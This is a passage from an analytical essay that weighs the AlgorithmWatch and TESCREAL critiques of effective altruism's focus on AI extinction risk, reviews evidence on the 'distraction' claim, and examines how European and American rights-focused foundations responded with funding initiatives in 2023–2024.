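Berkey criticises the movement as one of its supporters. Digital rights groups have more objections, stated most fully in AlgorithmWatch's September 2025 position paper by Michele Loi (lead author), Müller and Spielkamp. The paper's evidence of political influence is thin, as the example of Senator Heinrich's fellow showed, but most of the paper is about how effective altruists reason.

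In its paper, AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously, accepts that future people matter morally, and is willing to borrow forecasting and other quantitative methods. In a footnote, it calls AI companies' tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers justified. But it objects to letting such risks dominate. It defines longtermism in its strong form, as the view that far-future effects should dominate decisions. Someone who holds the weaker view that the far future should weigh heavily could agree with much of the paper.

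### A small probability times a vast future

Longtermists often compare options by expected value, which means multiplying how good or bad an outcome would be by its probability. The future could contain far more people than the present. Müller and Spielkamp argue that, by this reasoning, even a speculative chance of extinction outweighs any harm to people alive now, so a calculation based on guesses can override human rights.

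Suppose, for illustration, that the future could hold 100 trillion people (10¹⁴). A 1% chance of losing that future counts for as much as the certain loss of a trillion lives, or 125 times today's population. A grant that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a billion saves 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁹ = 100,000 lives in expectation. By this reckoning, it does 100 times as much good as a health programme that costs the same and is certain to save 1,000 people.

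Nobody can measure a change of one in a billion, so the donor has to guess, and the result depends heavily on the guess.

| What the donor assumes about the grant | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| It lowers the risk by one in a billion | 100,000 |
| It lowers the risk by one in a trillion | 100 |
| 10% chance of the first, 90% chance of the second | 10,090 |
| 51% chance that it lowers the risk by one in a billion, 49% chance that it raises it by as much | 2,000 |
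| The same, with the two chances swapped | −2,000 |

If the true figure is one in a trillion, the health programme is the better choice. But a donor who gives the higher figure only a one-in-ten chance still gets an average of 10,090 lives, nearly all of them from the higher figure. Averaging several guesses does not make the estimate conservative, because the most extreme guess dominates the average.

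The last two rows are more troubling because they allow for grants that may raise the risk, as critics say of Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. If the donor's confidence in such a grant falls from 51% to 49%, the grant goes from being twice as good as the health programme to being harmful, and nobody has evidence precise enough to distinguish those two levels of confidence.

AlgorithmWatch also argues that rights do not belong in expected-value calculations. It cites the philosopher Robert Nozick, who treated rights as limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. If a government could lower the risk by one in a billion by reading every biologist's private messages, an expected-value calculation would weigh the biologists' privacy against 100,000 lives, and the lives would probably outweigh it. If privacy is a limit, the government may not read the messages, however large the future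 population is.

This is a good argument against policies that violate rights, but a weaker one against grants. A foundation that pays for safety research instead of a lawsuit over a welfare algorithm violates nobody's rights. To fault that choice, AlgorithmWatch would have to show that people whose rights are at stake now have a stronger claim to aid than people who may never exist.

The best reply to the arithmetic is that hardly anyone working on AI risk relies on it. Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, points out that people who worry about advanced AI generally expect it soon, and that longtermist philosophers treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to escape. If the probability is larger, the argument need not count future generations. A 0.38% risk of extinction comes to about 30 million expected deaths in a world of eight billion people. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) makes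 a similar point from ordinary risk management, in reply to a *Nature* editorial that had urged people to stop talking about "AI doomsday". It argues that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it.

### Estimates that nobody can check

The figure of 0.38% comes from a forecasting tournament in late 2022. It was the median estimate that people with strong forecasting records gave for the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The median among AI experts was 3%, but a quarter of them said 12% or more and another quarter 0.25% or less. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) calls the tournament the best exercise of its kind but argues that governments should not rely on its numbers.

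A forecaster can justify a probability in only a few ways. Insurers use past cases, but no past case resembles extinction by AI. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that counting the deaths AI has caused so far would probably give a very low figure. That figure would describe today's technology, not the future systems that people fear. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know the physics that connects small impacts to large ones. No comparable theory covers technological progress and politics.

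That leaves personal judgement, and a forecaster with a good record may deserve trust without explaining her reasoning. But a record on elections is a poor guide to how well she forecasts extinction, and it might not even show whether she tends to exaggerate the probability of rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of ten thousand. Showing that the first is better would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

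They suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and the forecasting community overlaps strongly with effective altruism. Policymakers also misread the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%.

EA researchers often admit how weak the figures are. Müller and Spielkamp cite a draft report from 2021 that put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%. They note that researchers call such estimates "highly-unstable", but object that the figures influence decisions anyway.

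Hickman (2024) replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities help inform policy. Hickman, who works at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that stating them lets others track who has been right about AI progress. This is true for milestones a few years away, which Narayanan and Kapoor also think are worth forecasting, but not for extinction.

A reader's comment under their essay, that uncertainty weakens both sides of the argument, is harder to answer. If nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it. They place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, and favour policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. The published safety plans and whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 would probably qualify, while a ban on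 superintelligence would not.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes that experts keep giving numbers but show how much ignorance lies behind them. Each expert would give three figures that add up to one: their certainty that there will be a catastrophe, their certainty that there won't, and how much they don't know. An expert who puts the chance of extinction at 25% might mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, which leaves no room for ignorance. She might also mean 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996, in which case her evidence against a catastrophe is still three times as strong as her evidence for one, but she has hardly any of either. A minister who hears only "25%" cannot tell which she means. Lohn works at CSET, the Georgetown think tank built with Open Philanthropy's money, so at least some EA-funded institutions take this objection seriously.

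### Is advanced AI inevitable?

AlgorithmWatch accuses both the optimists and the pessimists of technological determinism because they assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, is on its way. On that assumption, the main question left is how to make AGI share human values. Political debate then leaves out whether to build it, who should build it and under what limits, before voters have had a say.

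The paper quotes Sam Altman's statement that OpenAI knows how to build AGI and an essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who calculate that the effective "cognitive labor" of AI models grows more than twentyfold a year. The essay covers many problems that advanced AI could bring, but Müller and Spielkamp complain that it never mentions the environmental harm from the race to build it.

In September 2025 AlgorithmWatch called such systems hypothetical, a description that was much harder to defend by December 2026. AI systems have proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them.

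A later prediction, by the philosopher Alice Crary, has held up less well. In April 2026 she saw no clear reason to expect language models to become "agentic" (Crary (2026), in *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, a public lecture). Companies now run them as agents, sometimes in large teams. Crary's demanding sense of agency requires the ability to step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Models may still lack that ability, but they can speed up research or do damage without it.

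Fast progress makes the forecast more credible, but the outcome is not inevitable, because companies still choose to train each model and governments still choose to let them. AlgorithmWatch is right about Altman's rhetoric, but its charge of determinism fits many people in AI safety badly. The paper's own example of gloomy determinism is an article in which Yudkowsky demanded that AI development be shut down, which suggests he thinks it can be stopped. The Future of Life Institute has asked for a pause and then a ban. MacAskill, in the memo *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, sees a "reasonable chance" that AI will not surpass people within ten years.

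The objection fits Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI better, because a donor that pays to be close to AI developers may help bring about what it expects.

### The appearance of neutrality

Almost everyone agrees that human extinction would be terrible, so preventing it is easy to present as a cause above politics. AlgorithmWatch thinks this is misleading because ranking causes by their measurable benefits is a utilitarian method that looks impartial. Dignity and justice are hard to measure, so they rank lower even though no one has argued that they matter less.

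Müller and Spielkamp suggest that the method may miss one risk. Human rights violations could erode democracy, weakened democracies could fail to cooperate, and the world could then fail to prevent a catastrophe. They consider this about as plausible a route to collapse as AI that escapes human control, although they admit that their charge of bias needs empirical research.

MacAskill's memo, *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, is a partial answer. It lists "democracy preservation", coups carried out with AI, and people's gradual loss of power among the causes effective altruists should take up, so their methods can evidently accommodate such risks. But it also supports the complaint about past practice, because MacAskill describes the supply of people for many of these areas as "almost nonexistent".

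Brennan's more ambitious reply is that the disagreement is about facts, and philosophy hardly matters. On this view, anyone who believes that AI might kill everyone within thirty years will worry about AI, and anyone who doesn't will worry more about climate change. But in the movement's own 2024 survey, Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, respondents who endorsed longtermism, or favoured unlikely projects with very large payoffs, tended to give AI risk a higher priority. Those who deferred to mainstream experts tended to give it a lower one. These are correlations, and some people may have adopted the philosophy because they were already worried about AI, but it still seems to matter more than Brennan allows.

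No way of setting priorities is neutral, and AlgorithmWatch openly starts from justice and autonomy. But it goes too far in concluding that "genuine dialogue remains impossible" until longtermists give up their method of weighing risks. In the survey that Ballan describes, respondents would on average give 35.0% of the movement's resources to longtermist causes and 36.6% to near-term causes that help people. People who let the far future override everything else would not split resources so evenly.

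### The movement's members and the public

If the method leaves this much to judgement, it matters who is judging. Critics argue that a small group of similar people decides which AI risks get money, and that people tend to notice dangers that could affect them. Such a group will probably underrate harms to migrants, benefit claimants and badly paid workers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the argument to the global South, and quotes an earlier charge by one of its authors that wealthy people in the North are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

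The movement's own figures confirm that the group is narrow. Of the 2,078 people who answered its 2024 survey, 68.8% were men, and three quarters of those who gave their ethnicity were white. The median age was 31. Around 30% of those who named a university had attended one ranked in the top 25. Nearly half lived in the United States or Britain, and only about 7% in low- and middle-income countries. Politically, 70% leaned left, 7.3% were libertarian and 4.5% leaned right. Nobody knows how well the respondents represent the movement, since its most committed members are probably the most likely to answer. Women make up a higher share of more recent recruits.

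The second premise is weaker. Ballan reports that about 70% of respondents gave global health and poverty a top or near-top priority, the same share as for AI risk. Few of them are likely to die of malaria, so people can care about dangers that don't threaten them personally. However, the most committed members lean further towards longtermist causes, giving 38.9% of resources to these and 29.6% to near-term human causes.

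Worry about extinction is also more common outside the movement than the critics suggest. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed in July 2023 with the Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction. Agreement was lower among elite students, at about 40% of Harvard undergraduates surveyed in 2024. The voter poll was for Colson's AI Policy Institute, which campaigns on the subject, and agreeing with a sentence requires no commitment. Sharing a popular opinion also doesn't give an unrepresentative group a mandate to spend tens of millions of dollars on it, but most foundations, including those that fund digital rights groups, lack such a mandate too.

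### Transhumanism and eugenics

Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to be a longtermist, make the most hostile argument. In an April 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they grouped seven ideas under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Supporters of the first four look forward, in different ways, to enhanced humans or artificial minds that far exceed present ones. Rationalism here means the community that Yudkowsky founded to improve human reasoning.

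Gebru and Torres's argument is partly historical. They hold that the outlook behind much of the effort to build AGI comes from twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. One link is the biologist Julian Huxley, a leading eugenicist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957. They say the eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people building AGI. As a result, they argue, these people produce systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, and use the language of "safety" to avoid answering for it.

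Crary traces the part of this history closest to effective altruism. Nick Bostrom joined the Extropians' email list as a graduate student and co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In 2002 he coined the term "existential risk", which Crary takes to mean threats to humanity's potential to become something posthuman. Toby Ord was working with Bostrom by 2006, three years before Ord co-founded Giving What We Can. The familiar story that effective altruists began with malaria nets and discovered AI later is therefore incomplete.

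People who fear AI today do not necessarily think like eugenicists. Brennan grants that the acronym usefully exposes assumptions common in Silicon Valley, such as the belief that human minds are not unique, but argues that Torres treats anyone who holds one of the seven ideas as if they held them all. The label covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that people who delay it are responsible for deaths. Globaia's outline of the paper is more careful, noting that many people who work on AI do not know how close they are to these ideologies.

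The history of a fear also does not show whether it is justified. Whether people can control an advanced AI system depends on the system and its safeguards, not on who worried about it first. To complete their argument, Gebru and Torres would need to show that funders or companies make discriminatory choices because of these ideas. Biased training data, cheap labour and commercial haste explain many of the same harms.

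Gebru and Torres's practical advice is less divisive. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because safety protocols can be developed for those, instead of a system meant to do everything. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban on superintelligence would push companies in the same direction.

### What AI companies gain from talk of extinction

AlgorithmWatch argues that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to worry about, because its profits are safe unless AI escapes control, and then nobody will be left to care about them. Rules on biased software or the environmental damage of data centres would cost the company money now. It can therefore fund safety research and look responsible while avoiding answering for the harm it already does.

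Crary calls this reputation laundering. She quotes Elon Musk, who has described his businesses as "philanthropy" and called MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* "a close match for my philosophy". She argues that longtermism makes building AGI seem so important that injustice and environmental damage look minor.

These arguments show a motive, but the evidence that companies act on it is patchy. Müller and Spielkamp looked at job advertisements from Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2025 and found fewer research posts on societal impacts than on more speculative dangers. Advertisements from a single day are weak evidence of how a company spends its money.

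The companies' response to actual bills is better evidence, and it suggests the opposite. OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047 and Anthropic asked for changes to it, and companies rarely fight rules that don't burden them. AlgorithmWatch also wrote that these schools of thought fit well with the politics of "the current US administration", which has since targeted effective altruism.

The objection is much stronger against voluntary schemes. Companies could show concern about catastrophe, with little extra burden, by promising access at Bletchley and signing the EU's code of practice. Some EA donors also have financial stakes in AI companies, a more concrete basis for the suspicion than anything in longtermist philosophy.

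### Three experiments on the distraction claim

Several of these objections matter more if focusing on extinction distracts from present harms. AlgorithmWatch treats this claim as established, writing that speculation about future disasters "redirects attention and resources" away from AI's concrete harms. Five months earlier, two political scientists at the University of Zurich had tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi 2025).

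They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and lead texts about existential risks, others read about immediate risks or about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not distort the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant their impact would be.

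Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance. The table shows the effects of the existential-risk headlines. The adjusted p-value is the probability of finding an effect at least that large if the headlines had none, corrected for the number of tests.

| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
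| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made existential risks seem more real. Only one of the seven estimates for immediate harms is negative. In the second experiment, participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just misses statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level. The larger third experiment found no such drop, and its results make a drop of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. Its participants also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever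 headlines they had read.

The participants came from a paid survey panel balanced for gender and ideology, and each took part only once. Months of news coverage could have different effects from five headlines. Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* went much further, stating that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* offers a better interpretation, counting the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaving open the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention.

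Readers probably see fewer stories about extinction than the dispute suggests. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) analyzed news about AI's negative effects and found that existential risks featured in 6.7% of North American coverage and 9.0% of European coverage. Societal risks featured in 50.9% of the North American coverage.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they concluded that nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health, raise more concern. If they are right, people who fear extinction have a practical reason to talk about present harms, as the Future of Life Institute has begun to do.

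### Legislators' time and foundations' money

People can worry more about one danger without worrying less about another. A survey participant can rate both at eight out of ten, and reading about one may make AI in general seem more threatening. A parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings, however, has less time for recruitment software if it spends more on loss of control, and a foundation has to divide a fixed budget among its grants. The public could therefore become more worried about present harms while legislators and donors neglect them.

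Evidence on legislators gives the distraction claim little support. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared American state committees' reports on AI with research on how people use computers. The committees put significantly less emphasis on unlikely, high-stakes dangers than the researchers did. Misinformation came up in 44% of the committee reports and 46% of the relevant papers, and overreliance on AI came up in 27% of the reports and 32% of the papers.

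Present harms also compete with one another for attention. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examined what members of 33 parliaments said about AI and work. Copyright and the protection of media and creative work took up 36.1% of their talk about regulation and restriction. Human oversight, safeguards for platform work and software that manages workers together took up 13.0%, the smallest share. Digital rights groups can therefore lose legislators' attention to issues that have no connection to effective altruism. The figures cannot show whether talk of extinction displaces other concerns, because extinction would hardly arise in debates about work.

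President Biden's executive order of October 2023 followed months of publicity about extinction and drew on RAND's advice, but it also covered bias, privacy, fraud and job losses. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* records that a House of Lords committee in Britain warned that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, so legislators could evidently resist the distraction if they noticed it.

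Critics have better examples in Britain and Brussels. Three of the four roundtables on risk at Bletchley dealt largely with extreme dangers, while the fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness. The British government said that existing international and national processes were better placed to handle such harms. In Brussels, large-scale discrimination was removed from the code of practice's list of mandatory risks. In both cases officials had limited places to fill and gave fewer to present harms, though companies and governments had their own reasons for preferring those choices.

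The evidence about foundations is older and thinner. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. These are two prominent grantees of one foundation, which may have planned the grants before the publicity began. The grants show only that the money did not stop immediately.

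Most of the money that EA donors spend on AI would not otherwise have gone to digital rights groups. Moskovitz and Tuna would more likely have funded malaria nets, pandemic research or farm animal welfare than lawsuits over facial recognition. Any money that AI safety has diverted from other work probably came from the movement's other causes.

Digital rights groups can still lose out, because a well-funded think tank answers more consultations, trains more applicants for government jobs and meets more officials. This disadvantage comes from unequal resources and would remain even if every voter cared equally about both kinds of risk. A foundation that accepts the distraction argument will want to change what people say about AI, whereas one more worried about unequal resources will want to give digital rights groups more money.

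## How rights-based funders first responded, 2023–2024

The European AI and Society Fund worried mainly about unequal resources. Its ten-page June 2023 review, *Who's funding AI & Society work in Europe?*, includes about half a page on effective altruism and the donors behind it. By then it pooled contributions from 14 foundations and supported 30 organisations. The fund wanted to know how to bring in more donors.

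The fund asked its grantees about their finances in February 2023. Julia Reinhardt, who had surveyed foundations for the fund in 2021, interviewed 11 European foundations that had not joined it, and the fund's staff read public information about 32 more. The review also draws on an interview about the United States with a programme manager at the MacArthur Foundation. Reinhardt had consulted Open Philanthropy in 2021 as a funder worth learning from, but it is not on any of the review's lists.

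The survey of grantees was voluntary and confidential. The staff promised confidentiality because grantees fear that talking openly about money will hurt their chances of getting more. They set no format, to spare grantees work, so the answers are hard to compare. The survey also left out every organisation that wanted to work on AI but had no grant from the fund.

### Precarious grantees and slow foundations

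Even the best-known digital rights groups had small budgets. Grantees from other fields, such as health, migration and the environment, were more secure because they could draw on more foundations and on EU programmes. But many grantees said that without a further grant they would have to sharply cut or stop their work on AI. Some could offer their staff only short contracts. Grantees most wanted several years of core funding, which pays for general running costs rather than a single project.

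The grantees named 41 foundations that supported them, but two thirds of the grantees had money from at least one of the fund's own partner foundations. For core funding, they relied heavily on the Open Society Foundations, Bosch and Luminate. Several were anxious because some of these foundations were rethinking their strategies. Groups in Germany found money more easily than groups in Spain or Poland, which publish mostly in their own languages and struggle to get noticed abroad.

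Public money was a poor substitute. An EU programme on citizens' rights had €16 million for five priorities, one of which was fundamental rights in the digital age. Some grantees did not apply because there was too much paperwork.

The foundations Reinhardt interviewed were interested in AI but slow to pay for work on it. Most described their purpose as democracy and understood that technology now affects it. But the war in Ukraine, the climate and inflation were already competing for their money, and many trustees and staff thought AI was too technical for them. At one foundation, a programme manager saw how AI spread extremism among young migrants, but the leadership worried that the subject would "dilute" the foundation's work. The publicity after ChatGPT's release helped staff like this manager make their case. The fund thought foundations could understand what AI does to society without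 computer scientists, and could hire consultants for anything technical.

### Elon Musk and the Future of Life Institute

Near the end of its review, in a passage on new philanthropy, the European AI and Society Fund complained that "a flood of Silicon Valley money" had gone into effective altruism and had helped drive the story of existential risk from AI. It added that donors who made their fortunes in technology tend to direct their foundations more closely than traditional donors do, with fewer checks. The review gives no figures for this money and no evidence of its effect on the debate, although Open Philanthropy's grants on AI alone, $330 million by 2023, make it easy to believe that the sums were large.

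The fund's example was the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter about ten weeks earlier. The institute attended many of the same meetings in Brussels as the fund's grantees and presented itself as a civil society organisation. But the fund wrote that Elon Musk's foundation largely funded the institute, and that most people who signed the letter already had a voice in policy through industry or academia. Many policymakers would mistake the institute's position for the "civil society view".

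The statement about Musk was wrong. The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* show that it began 2022 with net assets of $537 million and received only $21,898 from donors that year. Nearly all its wealth came from cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, who gave it $665.8 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, according to InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)*. The Musk Foundation gave $4.2 million that year, about 0.6% as much. On its *Finances* page, the Future of Life Institute calls Buterin its "largest donor by far" and mentions Musk as a donor only for seed money soon after it started in 2014.

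The error probably came from the press. On 29 March 2023 a Reuters story, which Lincoln Daily News ran as *Musk, experts urge pause on AI systems, citing 'risks to society'*, cited the EU's transparency register in naming the Musk Foundation, the EA group Founders Pledge and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation as the institute's main funders. The German broadcaster DW repeated the claim but named only Musk. Organisations write their own entries in that register, so the institute may share the blame for an outdated entry. On 5 April, about two months before the fund published its review, Reuters corrected another of its stories to call the Musk Foundation a major donor rather than the primary one.

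The mistake matters because money from Musk, who would soon compete with OpenAI, suggests a commercial motive, while an unconditional gift from Buterin two years before the letter does not. Founders Pledge would also have been a better example of an EA tie than Musk. The fund's broader worry about technology fortunes still holds, since Buterin also made his money in technology and the institute still depends on very few donors. For 2025, the German parliament's lobby register (Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) records donations of about €38.5 million to the institute, nearly all from the Lightcone Foundation.

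The fund's prediction about policymakers is more plausible, though the fund named nobody who had made the mistake. In a description accompanying Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, the institute calls itself the "civil society champion" of the UN Secretary-General's recommendations on AI, a role it shared with the governments of France and Finland. That November the British government counted it among the academic and civil society guests at Bletchley.

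But it is hard to say that these officials were mistaken to call the Future of Life Institute civil society. The institute is a non-profit that takes no money from companies trying to build AGI, and by its own account it had supported the AI Act and the EU's proposed rules on liability for AI. Replying to critics of the pause letter, it listed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power as harms that AI already causes, and said that addressing these and the dangers of advanced AI were "not mutually exclusive challenges". The fund had good reason to object to officials listening only to the institute, because they would hear little from migrants, gig workers or benefit claimants. Its objection to the label was weaker, since civil society has no single view and the fund's 30 grantees could not claim to represent all of it either.

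Officials did listen to the fund's side. Campos and Schiff consider AI ethics unusually successful for such a young field, because government AI strategies overwhelmingly include long sections on ethical questions. But getting a problem into a strategy is much easier than getting money or a binding rule for it, and the fund's grantees were short of both.

### Lunches, introductions and champions

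The fund proposed almost nothing that would address its complaint. It planned to help grantees with fundraising and introduce them to foundations that accept applications only by invitation. It offered foundations more of its "learning lunches", informal briefings where they could meet grantees and ask basic questions, along with training for staff who found AI intimidating. It also wanted to revive a dormant network of digital rights funders and improve its communications with philanthropists.

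The fund's most original idea was a network of "champions", which would connect and advise people pushing for AI work inside their foundations. Reinhardt had found that a foundation usually starts to fund work on AI because one person inside it pushes for it. Such people were often alone in their institutions. In one case, a programme manager trained in computer science kept pointing out where technology affected the foundation's other work. Elsewhere, a trustee took an interest and paid for two conferences, but the staff thought the field too complicated to go further.

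These measures strengthen the European AI and Society Fund's own side. They did not include telling officials in Brussels who pays for the Future of Life Institute, rebutting arguments about extinction or starting a conversation with EA donors. Even the communications strategy was for foundations, not for the policymakers whose confusion worried the fund. The fund left effective altruism out of its web summary of the review.

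Several of the ideas also predated the complaint. In June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released, the fund and the German foundation Stiftung Mercator held a workshop for funders at RightsCon, a conference on digital rights. Wulf writes in *Four No-Brainers for Funders* that they discussed long-term core grants, more cooperation between funders, introductions between grantees, and greater openness from foundations about what they fund. She does not mention effective altruism. The fund would probably have proposed much the same in 2023 if the movement had never taken an interest in AI.

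The plan could still help with the problem of unequal resources. The EU took more than three years to agree the AI Act, and a group that hires people on short contracts will struggle to follow such a law from proposal to enforcement. But it was doubtful whether enough foundations would pay. MacArthur's programme manager reported that hardly any new American foundations had joined since 2020 and that interest in work against bias was already fading. The fund warned at the end of its review that philanthropy's interest in AI might have a limit, and that the fund would then have to reconsider its whole approach.

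### Vice President Harris and the $200 million pledge

Five months later, on 1 November 2023, the American vice-president, Kamala Harris, announced a large initiative by ten American foundations. She was speaking at the American embassy in London, the day before she joined Sunak's summit.

In *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Harris started with the dangers on Sunak's summit agenda, such as AI-designed bioweapons, which people often call "existential threats". She said these were profound and demanded global action. She then asked whether it is not also existential for an old man when a faulty algorithm removes him from his health plan, or for a family when biased facial recognition sends a young father to prison. She wanted "AI safety" to cover everything from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals. Two days earlier, unions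 and rights groups had complained that the summit was preoccupied with remote risks. Harris made a similar point more diplomatically, by broadening the summit's own terms to include present harms.

In the same speech she announced the foundations' commitment. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) names them as the Packard, Ford, Heising-Simons, MacArthur, Kapor and Mozilla foundations, the Democracy Fund, the Omidyar Network, the Open Society Foundations and the Wallace Global Fund. They would form a network to coordinate their grants around five aims:

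- protecting democracy and rights
- using AI for innovation in the public interest
- giving workers a say in how AI changes their jobs
- making AI companies more transparent and accountable
- supporting international rules.

The White House said the ten foundations had "collectively committed more than $200 million". Much of this, perhaps all of it, was not new. In *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest*, the MacArthur Foundation described the members as "already investing" that sum. Beasley (2023), in *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use*, reported for the development news site Devex that they had invested $200 million so far and had not said how much more would follow. None of the announcements gives the period over which they had spent the money.

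Comparing the pledge with Open Philanthropy's $330 million is risky, partly because the ten foundations' total covered a much wider field, including computer science education, election disinformation and economic research on competition and trade. The new part of the pledge was the coordination among foundations. Ford told Beasley that it mostly gave its AI grantees general support over several years and hoped to persuade other funders to do the same, as the European grantees had asked in February. It also hoped more foundations would join.

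The foundations' joint statement, published as the MacArthur Foundation's *Philanthropies Launch New Initiative to Ensure AI Advances the Public Interest*, describes "significant and tangible harms" that often fall on marginalised communities, lists threats to civil rights, workers and security, and promises research on "monopoly in the tech industry". It does not name effective altruism or existential risk. The Omidyar Network, one of the members, went slightly further when it introduced the same statement in *Philanthropies launch new initiative to ensure AI advances the public interest* (2023), writing of steering AI away from "both current and extreme harms".

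The pledge was therefore partly a response to the attention that existential risk was getting that week, though this was more true of Harris than of the foundations. Nothing in these documents suggests that any of the foundations had EA donors in mind. But they wanted to improve policymakers' understanding of AI and to get civil society "a seat at the table" when governments wrote international rules, and both aims resemble what those donors were paying for.

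### The Amsterdam summit

The fund soon tried its recruitment plan on a larger scale. On 11 June 2024 it held a one-day summit in Amsterdam with the Mozilla Foundation and the Global Philanthropy Project, and more than 50 funders came. Many of them worked on social justice, human rights or the environment and had little experience of technology. Mozilla's J. Bob Alotta opened the day by assuring them that AI was affecting the people they cared about most.

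In its account of the day, *It's About People*, the European AI and Society Fund repeated its advice that foundations could start from subjects they already knew. It also admitted that most grants paid groups to react, for instance by fighting a bad bill or critiquing a company's safety claims, while few funded them to do the slower work of deciding what they wanted AI to be used for and persuading others. The funders acknowledged that grantees wasted time trying to look different from similar organisations to win grants, and that donors could stop this by coordinating.

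This self-criticism was useful, and it fits a comparison with EA donors well, though the fund did not make that comparison. Open Philanthropy had been paying people to think about advanced AI for years before any bill existed, so EA-linked groups had proposals ready when politicians became interested. The fund's account of the summit lists technology companies, governments, venture capital and right-wing politics as the forces civil society faced, but not effective altruism or existential risk.

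### Build and Breakthrough

That summer the European AI and Society Fund announced two funding initiatives based on the same diagnosis in *Launching our new Build & Breakthrough initiatives to meet the AI challenge*. Build renewed the grants of 18 grantees from July 2024 to December 2025, at a total cost of €1.89 million. For Breakthrough, the fund wanted to raise at least €10 million more over 18 months and already had pledges of over €4 million.

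Breakthrough had four programmes. One would help groups use the AI Act and other European laws against harmful systems, and another would build a civil society network to press for human rights in global rules on AI. "New Political Thinking" would pay for the groups' own policy agenda, and "Writing New Narratives" would pay for stories about technology that begin with people's dignity and wellbeing. The last two went beyond the 2023 review, which had concentrated on helping organisations survive, and addressed the complaint from Amsterdam that civil society was always reacting.

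Build was small by the standards of EA philanthropy. It gave its 18 European grantees an average of €105,000 each for a year and a half. In 2023, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave the Horizon Institute $11.8 million, more than five times what the 18 received in total. A Build grant could keep one or two specialists employed, but the programme could not match Horizon's recruitment of staff for government offices.

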